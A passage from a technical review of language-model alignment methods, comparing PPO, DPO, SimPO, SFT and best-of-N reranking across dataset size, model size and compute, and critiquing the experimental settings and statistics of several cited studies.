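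Gou and Nguyen also found that more pairs could make DPO worse. DPO did better when trained on 20,000 pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart than on all 80,000, while PPO benefited from more prompts. But the smaller dataset was also cleaner, so the experiment varied quality along with quantity.

Xu and colleagues trained models with both methods on the full HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 170,000 comparisons, and on a helpfulness subset, which has around 44,000 training pairs by Gou and Nguyen's count. PPO scored 0.602 on the subset and 0.718 on the full set, while DPO scored 0.544 and 0.615. PPO's lead grew from 0.058 to 0.103, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a fixed $\beta$. However, the full set also covers harmlessness, so its pairs were more varied as well as more numerous.

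Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data more cleanly, but they used only one task and did not include PPO. The predicted crossing remains largely untested for PPO and DPO policies.

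## When does reranking beat fine-tuning?

The clearest measured reversal with dataset size is between SFT and reranking; none has been measured between PPO and DPO. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) found that reranking overtook SFT as the number of training problems grew. Because the task was maths, the scorer learned from right and wrong answers instead of preference pairs.

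### A crossing on grade-school maths

Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K for this study, with about 7,500 training problems and a human-written solution to each. Their models came from the GPT-3 family and had 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. For the SFT baseline, they trained a model on the written solutions for 20 epochs (passes over the data) and let it answer each test problem once. Reranking took four steps:

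1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the same solutions for only two epochs.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train another model, the verifier, on these labels for one epoch, so that it predicts the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions from the generator and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

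Supervised fine-tuning beat reranking on small training sets, but with more problems, reranking overtook it at both model sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The larger model needed fewer training problems for this to happen. On the full dataset, the 6-billion-parameter model with reranking slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

The evidence for the crossing is stronger for the smaller model, because Cobbe and colleagues ran every condition three times except reranking at 175 billion parameters, which they ran once. Raising or lowering the learning rate and batch size tenfold did not significantly improve results, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the crossing.

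Reranking used more compute than SFT. It generated 100 solutions per test problem where SFT generated one, and on the full dataset its verifier trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions. At equal compute, reranking might overtake SFT at a different dataset size. But reranking generated 100 solutions per problem at every dataset size, so the extra compute can't explain why it did badly on the small ones.

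Cobbe and colleagues think the verifier overfits when there are few problems. It can reduce its training loss by memorising the correct answer to each problem, and on a small dataset it does this before it learns to recognise sound reasoning. Sampling more solutions to the same problems doesn't remove this shortcut, because the correct answers stay the same.

Their tests of the verifier's design fit this account. A verifier that gave each finished solution a single score soon overfitted, while one that made a prediction after every token learned more slowly at first but ended up better. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the single-score verifier to a similar level. These results are good evidence that verifiers overfit, but weaker evidence that overfitting determines where the curves cross.

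### Reranking needs a good answer to choose from

A perfect scorer is no use if none of the sampled responses is good. If each response is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that $N$ samples include at least one good response is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 5\%$, 100 samples include at least one good one 99.4% of the time. That drops to 9.5% with $p = 0.1\%$, and getting back to 99.4% would take about 5,100 samples. Coverage varies between prompts, so a model can produce plenty of good candidates for most questions and none for the hardest ones.

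Fine-tuning can reduce coverage even as it improves the model's single best guess. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model for up to 100 epochs, its accuracy with one attempt rose more or less steadily, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its samples covered fewer possible solutions. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training the generator after two epochs.

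The generator's size also mattered more than the verifier's. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues, which are enough to pick a correct solution if the generator produces one.

### Fine-tuning learns faster from clean examples

Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, tried to explain the GSM8K result theoretically. In their simplified setting, a response is a string of $T$ bits, and a target rule writes the correct string one bit at a time. From a fixed class of rules, SFT chooses the one that makes the fewest next-bit errors on $n$ example strings. Reranking uses the same class to build a scorer and fits it to $n$ base-model responses labeled right or wrong. As on GSM8K, only the end of the response has to be right.

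SFT has the advantage if the class contains the target rule and the examples are exactly what that rule would write. The upper bounds on the two error rates are of order

$$\text{SFT: } \frac{d\log T}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reranking: } \frac{d\,T\log n}{n\,\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the class is and $\alpha$ is the coverage on the worst prompt. For strings of 100 bits, 100,000 examples and 50% coverage, the reranking bound is about 360 times as large. One way to understand the gap is that an example string reveals all 100 bits, whereas a label reveals only whether the last bit was right. If the whole string has to be correct, reranking's bound also grows only with $\log T$.

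But if no rule in the class matches the target, SFT can fail completely, no matter how many examples it gets. In training, the model predicts each bit from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own output. Suppose that in training, rule A gets only the first bit wrong and rule B gets two bits in the middle wrong. SFT selects A because it makes fewer errors. But in use, A's wrong first bit could cause errors in the rest of its string, while B recovers and always ends correctly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case like this in which SFT always picks a rule that never gets the final bit right, although another rule in the class always does.

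Reranking is less fragile here if coverage is adequate. If the scorer misjudges 0.1% of the base model's responses, then, ignoring constants, the bound guarantees a correct final bit about 90% of the time at 5% coverage but gives no guarantee at 0.1% coverage.

SFT can also lose to reranking when the class contains the target but the examples are noisy, meaning they reach the right answer by different routes. The number of examples SFT needs can then grow in proportion to $T$, while reranking's bound doesn't depend on $T$ if the class is finite. Both methods become perfect with enough examples in this case, but reranking may need fewer.

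GSM8K's problem writers were told to explain solutions in their own styles, so noisy examples are a plausible reason for SFT's slower progress. Somerstep and colleagues also suggest that the 175-billion-parameter model may not have been able to fit the written solutions perfectly. Neither account fully explains why the ranking reverses, because neither shows why SFT should lead at first. The best explanation is probably a mixture, in which SFT learns quickly but levels off while reranking starts slowly and ends higher, as naive Bayes and logistic regression respectively do. The theory allows this pattern but doesn't derive it, and it assumes one labelled response per prompt, not 100.

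They advise using SFT when the model class is rich enough to contain the target, and they expect SFT to improve relative to reranking as models become more expressive. On GSM8K, however, reranking took the lead earlier with the larger model. This doesn't refute that expectation, because a larger model would normally also have better coverage, which helps reranking.

### The result on newer models, at equal cost

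*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) removed the main unfairness of the 2021 comparison by giving both methods the same number of output tokens per problem. The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and the MATH benchmark. Reranking used its tokens for several separate solutions, which a trained verifier then ranked. SFT used them for one long response. Its training sequences each joined several wrong attempts to a correct one, to teach the model to keep trying.

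Reranking still outperformed SFT. With about 16,000 training examples, it matched SFT's performance using an eighth of the tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it did so using a sixth of the training data. Its lead grew when both the data and the token budget increased. The smallest dataset had 4,096 examples, more than half the size of GSM8K's training set, so the experiment could have missed an SFT lead on very small datasets.

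Whether SFT or reranking did better depended on the type of problem. Setlur and colleagues looked at how soon the base model's solutions to each problem reached the correct answer, and sorted the problems by how much this varied. SFT beat reranking when the variation was small and lost when it was large. It was large for most problems, so reranking won on average. This agrees with the bit-string theory, in which varied examples are harder to imitate.

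The SFT method here was unusual, and training on short, clean solutions might have given a different result. But in a separate test at the same token budget, reranking several short responses also beat s1, a published reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's long solutions.

### Too many samples expose the scorer's mistakes

Sampling more solutions for reranking can lower accuracy. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, since a larger sample is more likely to contain them.

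Even a very accurate scorer can cause this. Suppose 5% of responses are correct, 0.1% are wrong but score higher than any correct one, and the scorer ranks everything else properly. Reranking succeeds when a sample of N responses contains a correct response and no misleading ones, which has probability $0.999^N - 0.949^N$.

| Samples | Sample contains a correct response | Reranking returns a correct response |
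|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 4% |

The best choice is 77 samples, with a success rate of 91%. Beyond about 3,000, reranking does worse than returning a single random response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward that reranking loses compared with a good policy is at most of order

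$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

leaving out logarithms. $C$ measures how rare the good policy's responses are under the base model. If the good policy is just the base model restricted to correct answers, $C$ is $1/p$, or 20 when 5% of responses are correct. $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error (the root mean square) on the base model's responses. More samples shrink the coverage term but increase the other, because a small average error can hide large errors on rare responses, and a large sample will contain some of them.

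With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best $N$ is around 250 and the bound on the loss is about 0.24. If the scorer's error is ten times smaller, the best $N$ rises to about 1,170 and the bound falls to about 0.05. A better scorer therefore makes it worthwhile to sample more. Huang and colleagues show that the growth with $\sqrt{N}$ actually occurs on some problems, so it isn't just the result of a loose bound.

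The experiments held the number of samples at 8,192 and varied the scorer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, with Phi-3-Mini generating the answers.

| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

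On GSM8K, reranking with the weakest scorer was worse than not reranking. The largest scorer wasn't reliably the best either. It roughly tied with Llama-RM on GSM8K and was far behind it on MATH. (Whether the scorer is an explicit or an implicit reward model can matter too, since the two make different errors on unfamiliar text.)

So if a paper reports reranking at only one value of $N$ with one scorer, its result may mostly reflect those choices. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, true performance has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Developers who can check the true quality of responses to a sample of prompts can therefore tune $N$ by increasing it until performance starts to drop.

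Another approach is to change how responses are selected. Huang and colleagues designed a method that accepts responses at random, with a probability that rises with the score, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. With the weakest scorer on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the two strongest scorers, it made little difference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score. On GSM8K, this method's accuracy kept improving as $N$ grew, while that of ordinary reranking rose and fell.

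Researchers disagree about whether ordinary reranking needs replacing if $N$ is well tuned. Huang and colleagues prove that it can fall short of the best possible expected reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead judge it by win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the base model. They measure the scorer's error by how often it orders two responses wrongly. This suits reranking, which uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that reranking returns. By these measures, well-tuned reranking is optimal. But too large an $N$ still makes it worse, and they propose a variant to prevent that.

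### In translation, the metric changes the order

When fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, the same scorer can either train the policy or rerank its responses. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues compared these two uses in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023), on translation from English into German and French. They trained T5-Large, an older language model, with PPO and compared it with two ways of choosing among 100 candidate translations.

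Ordinary reranking used COMET-QE, a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations without a reference translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead compares each candidate with all the others, treating each of the others in turn as the reference, and picks the one that is most similar to them on average.

The next table compares PPO with ordinary reranking when both used COMET-QE as the scorer. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation. BLEURT is another neural metric, which neither method optimised. Each cell gives the PPO score first, then the reranking score.

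| Dataset | Training pairs | BLEU | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16, German | 500,000 | 36.0 / 31.5 | 44.7 / 53.8 | 75.9 / 75.9 |
| WMT15, French | 300,000 | 36.3 / 30.0 | 17.7 / 39.1 | 68.1 / 66.2 |
| IWSLT2017, German | 215,000 | 34.5 / 32.3 | 40.0 / 50.0 | 74.7 / 75.6 |
| IWSLT2017, French | 242,000 | 44.6 / 42.5 | 24.9 / 38.3 | 72.9 / 74.0 |

PPO always scored higher than reranking on BLEU, but lower on COMET-QE. Reranking's win on COMET-QE means little, because it chose each translation for that score. On WMT15, reranking nearly tripled the untuned model's COMET-QE score of 13.5 but lowered BLEU by 5.6 points and BLEURT by 1.9. Ramos and colleagues describe this as possible overfitting to the scorer. But BLEU is also biased, because it penalises good translations that use different words from the reference.

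BLEURT is the fairest of the three metrics, and on it the order depended on the dataset. PPO led on WMT15, the two methods tied on WMT16, and reranking led on both IWSLT datasets. The leads are only one or two points, with no error bars, so this may not be a true reversal. Dataset size can't explain the difference, because filtering cut the WMT datasets from millions of pairs to a few hundred thousand, which made all four datasets similar in size. Domain is a more likely cause, since WMT consists largely of news and IWSLT of talks.

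Minimum Bayes risk decoding gave a more consistent result. When both methods used COMET as the scorer, which is related to COMET-QE but uses references, minimum Bayes risk decoding beat PPO on BLEURT but lost on BLEU on all four datasets. It sometimes failed in bizarre ways, such as repeating the same sentence over and over when given a short headline to translate into German. Applying it to a PPO-trained model gave the best BLEURT scores on the WMT datasets, but on IWSLT it did slightly better without PPO.

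### Training can be cheaper than sampling

Reranking needs no policy training, but it adds computation to every response. On the WMT16 test set of 2,999 sentences, reranking took Ramos and colleagues 183 minutes, while a model trained with PPO took 5 minutes after 288 minutes of training. At those speeds, PPO takes less total time after about 4,900 sentences. For the other three datasets, the break-even point is between 5,700 and 7,700 sentences. Reranking would therefore be faster for a one-off job of 1,000 sentences, but a public translation service would pass the break-even point almost immediately. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) lists several methods meant to avoid this choice by training a policy to imitate the responses that reranking would pick.

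In maths, enough sampling can make up for a lack of reinforcement learning, at least with a perfect scorer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning against an answer checker, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many. Reinforcement learning made correct solutions that the base models could already produce more likely, but on some other problems the trained models' samples contained no correct solution.

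The number of attempts at which the order reverses depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models that write code for drawing pictures, cites 100 to 1,000 attempts for maths. For its own task it estimates between a million and 100 million, by extending fitted lines far beyond the measured range. Sampling on that scale isn't a practical substitute for training. The maths figure is also optimistic for reranking, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. A reranker has to find that attempt, and with hundreds of candidates its scorer may pick a wrong one that looks right.

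The base model's advantage at large $k$ also depends on how the reinforcement learning is done. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256 attempts, on base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve and gives the model guidance from a teacher on them before applying reinforcement learning. The teacher supplies solutions that the base model rarely or never writes, so training can increase coverage instead of reducing it.

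## Do rankings found on small models hold on larger ones?

On GSM8K, reranking overtook SFT at both model sizes that Cobbe and colleagues tried, and the larger model only made this happen sooner. But Li reports that the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters becomes the best at 7 billion. If Li is right, developers can't safely choose a method by testing on a small model.

### A method that goes from last to first

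Li trained four instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's training problems. SFT used the human-written solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the models' own responses. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with B for billions of parameters.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
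| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (token-level version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO is last among the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. DPO, IPO and KTO also overtake SFT.

GRPO, the online method, had the best score at 1.5B, but Li didn't run it on the larger models because each run needed two GPUs. So we don't know whether GRPO would still have led at 7B, and Li's advice to prefer SimPO at that size is based only on comparing offline methods.

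The evidence for a reversal also comes only from GSM8K. The reordering on MATH at 1.5B was within noise. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' average scores differed by at most 0.5 points at 1.5B and 0.7 points at 7B.

### SimPO's loss, and the settings it ran with

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) starts from a mismatch in DPO between training and generation. DPO's implicit reward compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, but the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the policy gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

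SimPO therefore drops the reference model and uses that average as the score:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Without dividing by $|y|$, a longer response would tend to get a lower score just because of its length, and training would overcompensate by inflating the probability of long text. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, one Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The other new term, $\gamma$, is a margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's.

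Suppose the preferred response averages a log-probability of −0.5 per token and the other averages −1.0. Their scores differ by 1.0 when $\beta = 2$, which exceeds a margin of 0.5, but by only 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 for SimPO. Li used $\gamma = 0.5 $ but set $\beta$ to 0.1, the value used for DPO. The two methods' $\beta$s aren't comparable, because DPO's multiplies a sum over all the tokens and SimPO's multiplies an average.

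The average log-probabilities of the two responses must differ by $\gamma/\beta$ to reach the margin. In Li's runs, $\gamma/\beta$ is 5, so a typical token of the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the other. In the four settings that Meng and colleagues chose, $\gamma/\beta$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.8, equivalent to factors of 1.1 to 2.2.

SimPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current difference in average log-probability between its two responses. With $\beta = 2$, this factor falls from 0.62 to 0.18 as $\Delta$ goes from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.60, so pairs that the model already separates well get almost as much weight as before. Meng and colleagues found that too large a margin lowers response quality and can eventually make the model degenerate.

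Li says the DPO variants ran with their published default settings, but this is wrong for SimPO, and Li didn't test the recommended $\beta$ at any size. Li's setting could explain why SimPO did so badly on the small models, even falling below the starting model at 3B, but not why it did so well at 7B with the same values.

Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO at about the size at which Li ranks it first, and on GSM8K it scored below the SFT models it started from. Accuracy fell from 28.1% to 22.2% for one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.5% to 35.3% for another. They had trained on general chat preferences, though, and on AlpacaEval SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in all four settings. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then, SimPO's ranking depends heavily on the training data and the benchmark.

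### Scoring leniently removes most of SimPO's lead

GSM8K's solutions put a marker before the final answer. The strict scoring rule, which Li used for the main results, counts a number only if it follows that marker. The lenient rule takes the last number in the response. Li gives both scores for most models.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B lenient | 7B strict | 7B lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
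| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

(The scores at 1.5B differ a little from those in the first table because they come from earlier runs.)

Under lenient scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, which is well within noise. SFT's lead at 1.5B barely changes. So under lenient scoring, SFT's lead disappears as the model grows, but SimPO doesn't clearly overtake it.

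But the lenient rule misses some correct answers that the strict rule counts. SimPO's lenient score at 7B is 4.9 points below its strict score, so at least 64 of its responses had the right answer after the marker but then another number, perhaps because the model kept writing. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads SFT by 5.5 points.

Li accepts that format drives the inversion at 7B and suggests that training without a reference model helps a policy learn the format. That may be true and useful, but a policy can learn where to put the answer without getting better at solving the problem.

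The evidence is stronger for the reversal between SFT and DPO. At 1.5B, SFT led by 3.5 points under the strict rule and 5.8 under the lenient one. In the later runs shown in the first table, it led by 5.3 points under the strict rule. At 7B, DPO led by 7.4 points under the strict rule and 4.7 under the lenient one. All of these gaps except the 3.5-point one are larger than the choice of test questions can explain, but the lenient lead at 7B would be in doubt if training runs there vary as much as DPO's did at 3B.

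Even this reversal may have more to do with data than with the two losses. The 7B model solved 76% of the problems before training, so it may have had little left to learn from the human-written solutions used for SFT. DPO's pairs came from the models' own responses. An SFT run on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the two explanations.

At 3B, whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one, so it could solve most of the problems but rarely used the marker. In Li's first run, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO ended with lenient scores of 42.9% and 40.6%. Li reads the strict scores as gains for SFT and DPO, but every method lowered the lenient score by about 20 points.

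### What else changed between 3B and 7B

Li updated all the weights of the three smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To check whether LoRA had caused the inversion, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA, and the order of SFT, DPO and SimPO stayed the same.

This makes LoRA a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. The full check needs a 7B model trained without LoRA, which was too big for the available hardware. Li also argues that size must be responsible because DPO's score rose by 68 points between 3B and 7B, even though LoRA was used at both sizes. But the untrained model's score rose by 65 points between the same sizes, so nearly all of that increase was there before DPO began.

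At 3B, SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in its first run without it, and SimPO scored 6.90% both ways. These matches could be coincidences, but training with and without LoRA would not normally produce identical scores for two methods.

The number of training steps may have changed too. The LoRA runs took 12 to 13 minutes at 3B and 335 to 362 minutes at 7B, about 27 times as long for a model just over twice the size. Li describes one training schedule for all sizes and doesn't explain the jump in run time. A slower software setup could explain it, but so could many more training steps.

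Li's code also failed to pass the random seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so every run of an offline method saw the same examples in the same order. At 1.5B, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

Li fixed the bug and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual runs between 36.9% and 41.1%. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs, so the published spread of zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO only reflects the bug. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points, which is too small to establish which is better, since changing the data order moved SimPO by up to 6.6 points at 1.5B.

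### Twenty variants of DPO, and too few runs to rank them

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and advises developers to use plain DPO.

The best variant was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this large would arise by chance only 1.3% of the time, which would usually count as significant. But with 19 comparisons, some method is likely to look good by luck, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. ORPO's 1.3% is above the corrected threshold of 0.26%, so its lead over DPO was not significant after the correction.

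The chance of detecting a one-point lead with five seeds is far below the 80% that Li states. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant had the same spread and were truly one point better, five runs of each would show a significant difference about 10% of the time without the correction and less than 1% of the time with it.

A true lead would have to be about 7.8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. One as large as ORPO's would pass only about one time in five. Even the uncorrected test would need about 80 runs of each method to detect a one-point lead reliably, so the correction isn't the main problem.

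The experiment rules out very large gains from these variants, but not gains of three or four points, which would matter to most developers. ORPO's lead may well be real, since plain SFT also beat DPO at this size.

The seed bug makes the sweep even harder to interpret. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, which suggests that the five runs were copies of each other. Yet the published accuracies of all 20 methods vary between seeds. In Li's tests the model always picks the most likely token, so copies should all get the same score, and Li doesn't explain the variation.

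### A fast start can end at a lower ceiling

Developers can also put more computation into training without making the model larger. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained a model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, on maths problems, with a program checking the answers. Runs with more compute made more passes over the same problems, so the amount of data did not change.

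They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent so far and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a small $C_{\text{mid}}$ improves quickly, but its ceiling can be high or low.

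Batch size, the number of responses in each update, is one example. With a batch of 768, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With a batch of 2,048, they were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours. The table shows what these curves imply if both runs start from a pass rate of 35%, a figure assumed here for illustration.

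| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 53% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 54% |
| 34,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The smaller batch is ahead by 14 points at 4,000 GPU-hours, so an experimenter who stopped there might reasonably abandon the larger batch, even though it performs better in the end.

Where the curves cross is much less certain than whether they cross. Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and estimated that a fitted ceiling has a margin of error of about 0.02. The two ceilings differ by 0.035, more than this margin. But if the lower ceiling were 0.62 and the higher one 0.635, the crossing would move from 34,000 GPU-hours to about 58,000.

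Allowing longer responses had a similar effect. Raising the response limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The run with the higher limit eventually overtook the other on the held-out problems and on a separate benchmark.

Batch size and response length are settings that any of these algorithms could use. Khatri and colleagues also compared five complete recipes, including ones published by DeepSeek and MiniMax, and cite the comparison as evidence that early leaders can fall behind. Their own recipe, ScaleRL, reached the highest ceiling. The DeepSeek recipe, based on GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its responses reached the length limit. In that case, the ranking at high compute reflects which recipe could keep training.

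### A component's value depends on the rest of the recipe

Some of the most important choices in each recipe aren't part of the algorithm it's named after. Generating text and training on it use different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision reduces this mismatch. This change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but removing it from the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model made little difference.

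The same thing happened with the loss function. PPO and GRPO stop updating on a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps training on it. In the early version of the recipe, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular modification of GRPO. In the finished recipe, with models of the same size as before, the two had about the same ceiling, and CISPO reached it more efficiently.

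Li also tested CISPO, and it failed, scoring 0.2% on GSM8K at 0.5B and 5.2% at 1.5B. Li kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and these limits applied to 73–85% of them. Khatri and colleagues set no lower limit and found that upper limits of 4, 5 and 8 worked equally well. This difference in settings is at least as likely as model size to explain why CISPO did better in their paper than in Li's.

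Khatri and colleagues ran some of their experiments on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which has 16 expert subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. ScaleRL reached a ceiling of 0.71 on this model. Using higher precision in the last layer improved the larger model's results, although it hardly mattered for the smaller model with ScaleRL.

GSPO, which computes probability ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens, was competitive with CISPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. When a run suddenly collapsed, restarting from a saved copy fixed it. On Scout, the larger model, repeated restarts didn't help, so GSPO was unusable. This is better evidence than Li's that size can change a ranking, although Khatri and colleagues say they can't be sure that their code had no bug.

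### Can a short run or a small model predict the winner?

If curves fitted to the early part of a run were reliable, developers could predict where one technique would overtake another without finishing the run. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, would have predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data, but the run levelled off near 65%.

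Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters by GRPO, once on maths and once on maths and code. They fitted the first 200 steps of each run with the S-shaped curve and with a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale of compute and has no ceiling. Over those steps, the two were often almost impossible to tell apart.

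Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were good for maths benchmarks but worse for coding and planning. The early part of a run may therefore not show whether the run is near a ceiling, in which case a ranking by estimated ceilings depends on which curve the researcher fits.

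The same difficulty arises when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two placements for a language model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Among the models they pretrained, which had 4 million to 134 million parameters, placing the layers before each block worked better. If each placement can have its own lowest possible error, the fitted curves cross at some larger size and the other placement becomes better, but if both share the same lowest possible error, the curves don't cross. The measurements couldn't show which assumption was right.

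Lourie and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about small experiments, if researchers tune them thoroughly. They tried many random settings at each model size and found that 7.9% came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. With only 4 settings per size, they saw no regular relationship between size and error, and they needed 256 per size to find an accurate one.

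This can also produce a false reversal. Suppose two methods are equally good at every size, but one is run with a poor setting. If that setting hurts performance a lot on a small model but only a little on a large one, the badly tuned method seems to catch up as models grow. SimPO's rise in Li's experiments would fit this pattern up to a point, since bad tuning that stops mattering can produce a tie but not a lead. Lourie and colleagues also studied pretraining, on far smaller models than Li's, so the pattern may not carry over to alignment.

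The best settings can also change as training scales up. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning agents follow a power law in compute. Li used one learning rate for every method and every size, but Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between preference methods. Holding the learning rate constant can favour different methods at different sizes, even though it makes an experiment look controlled.

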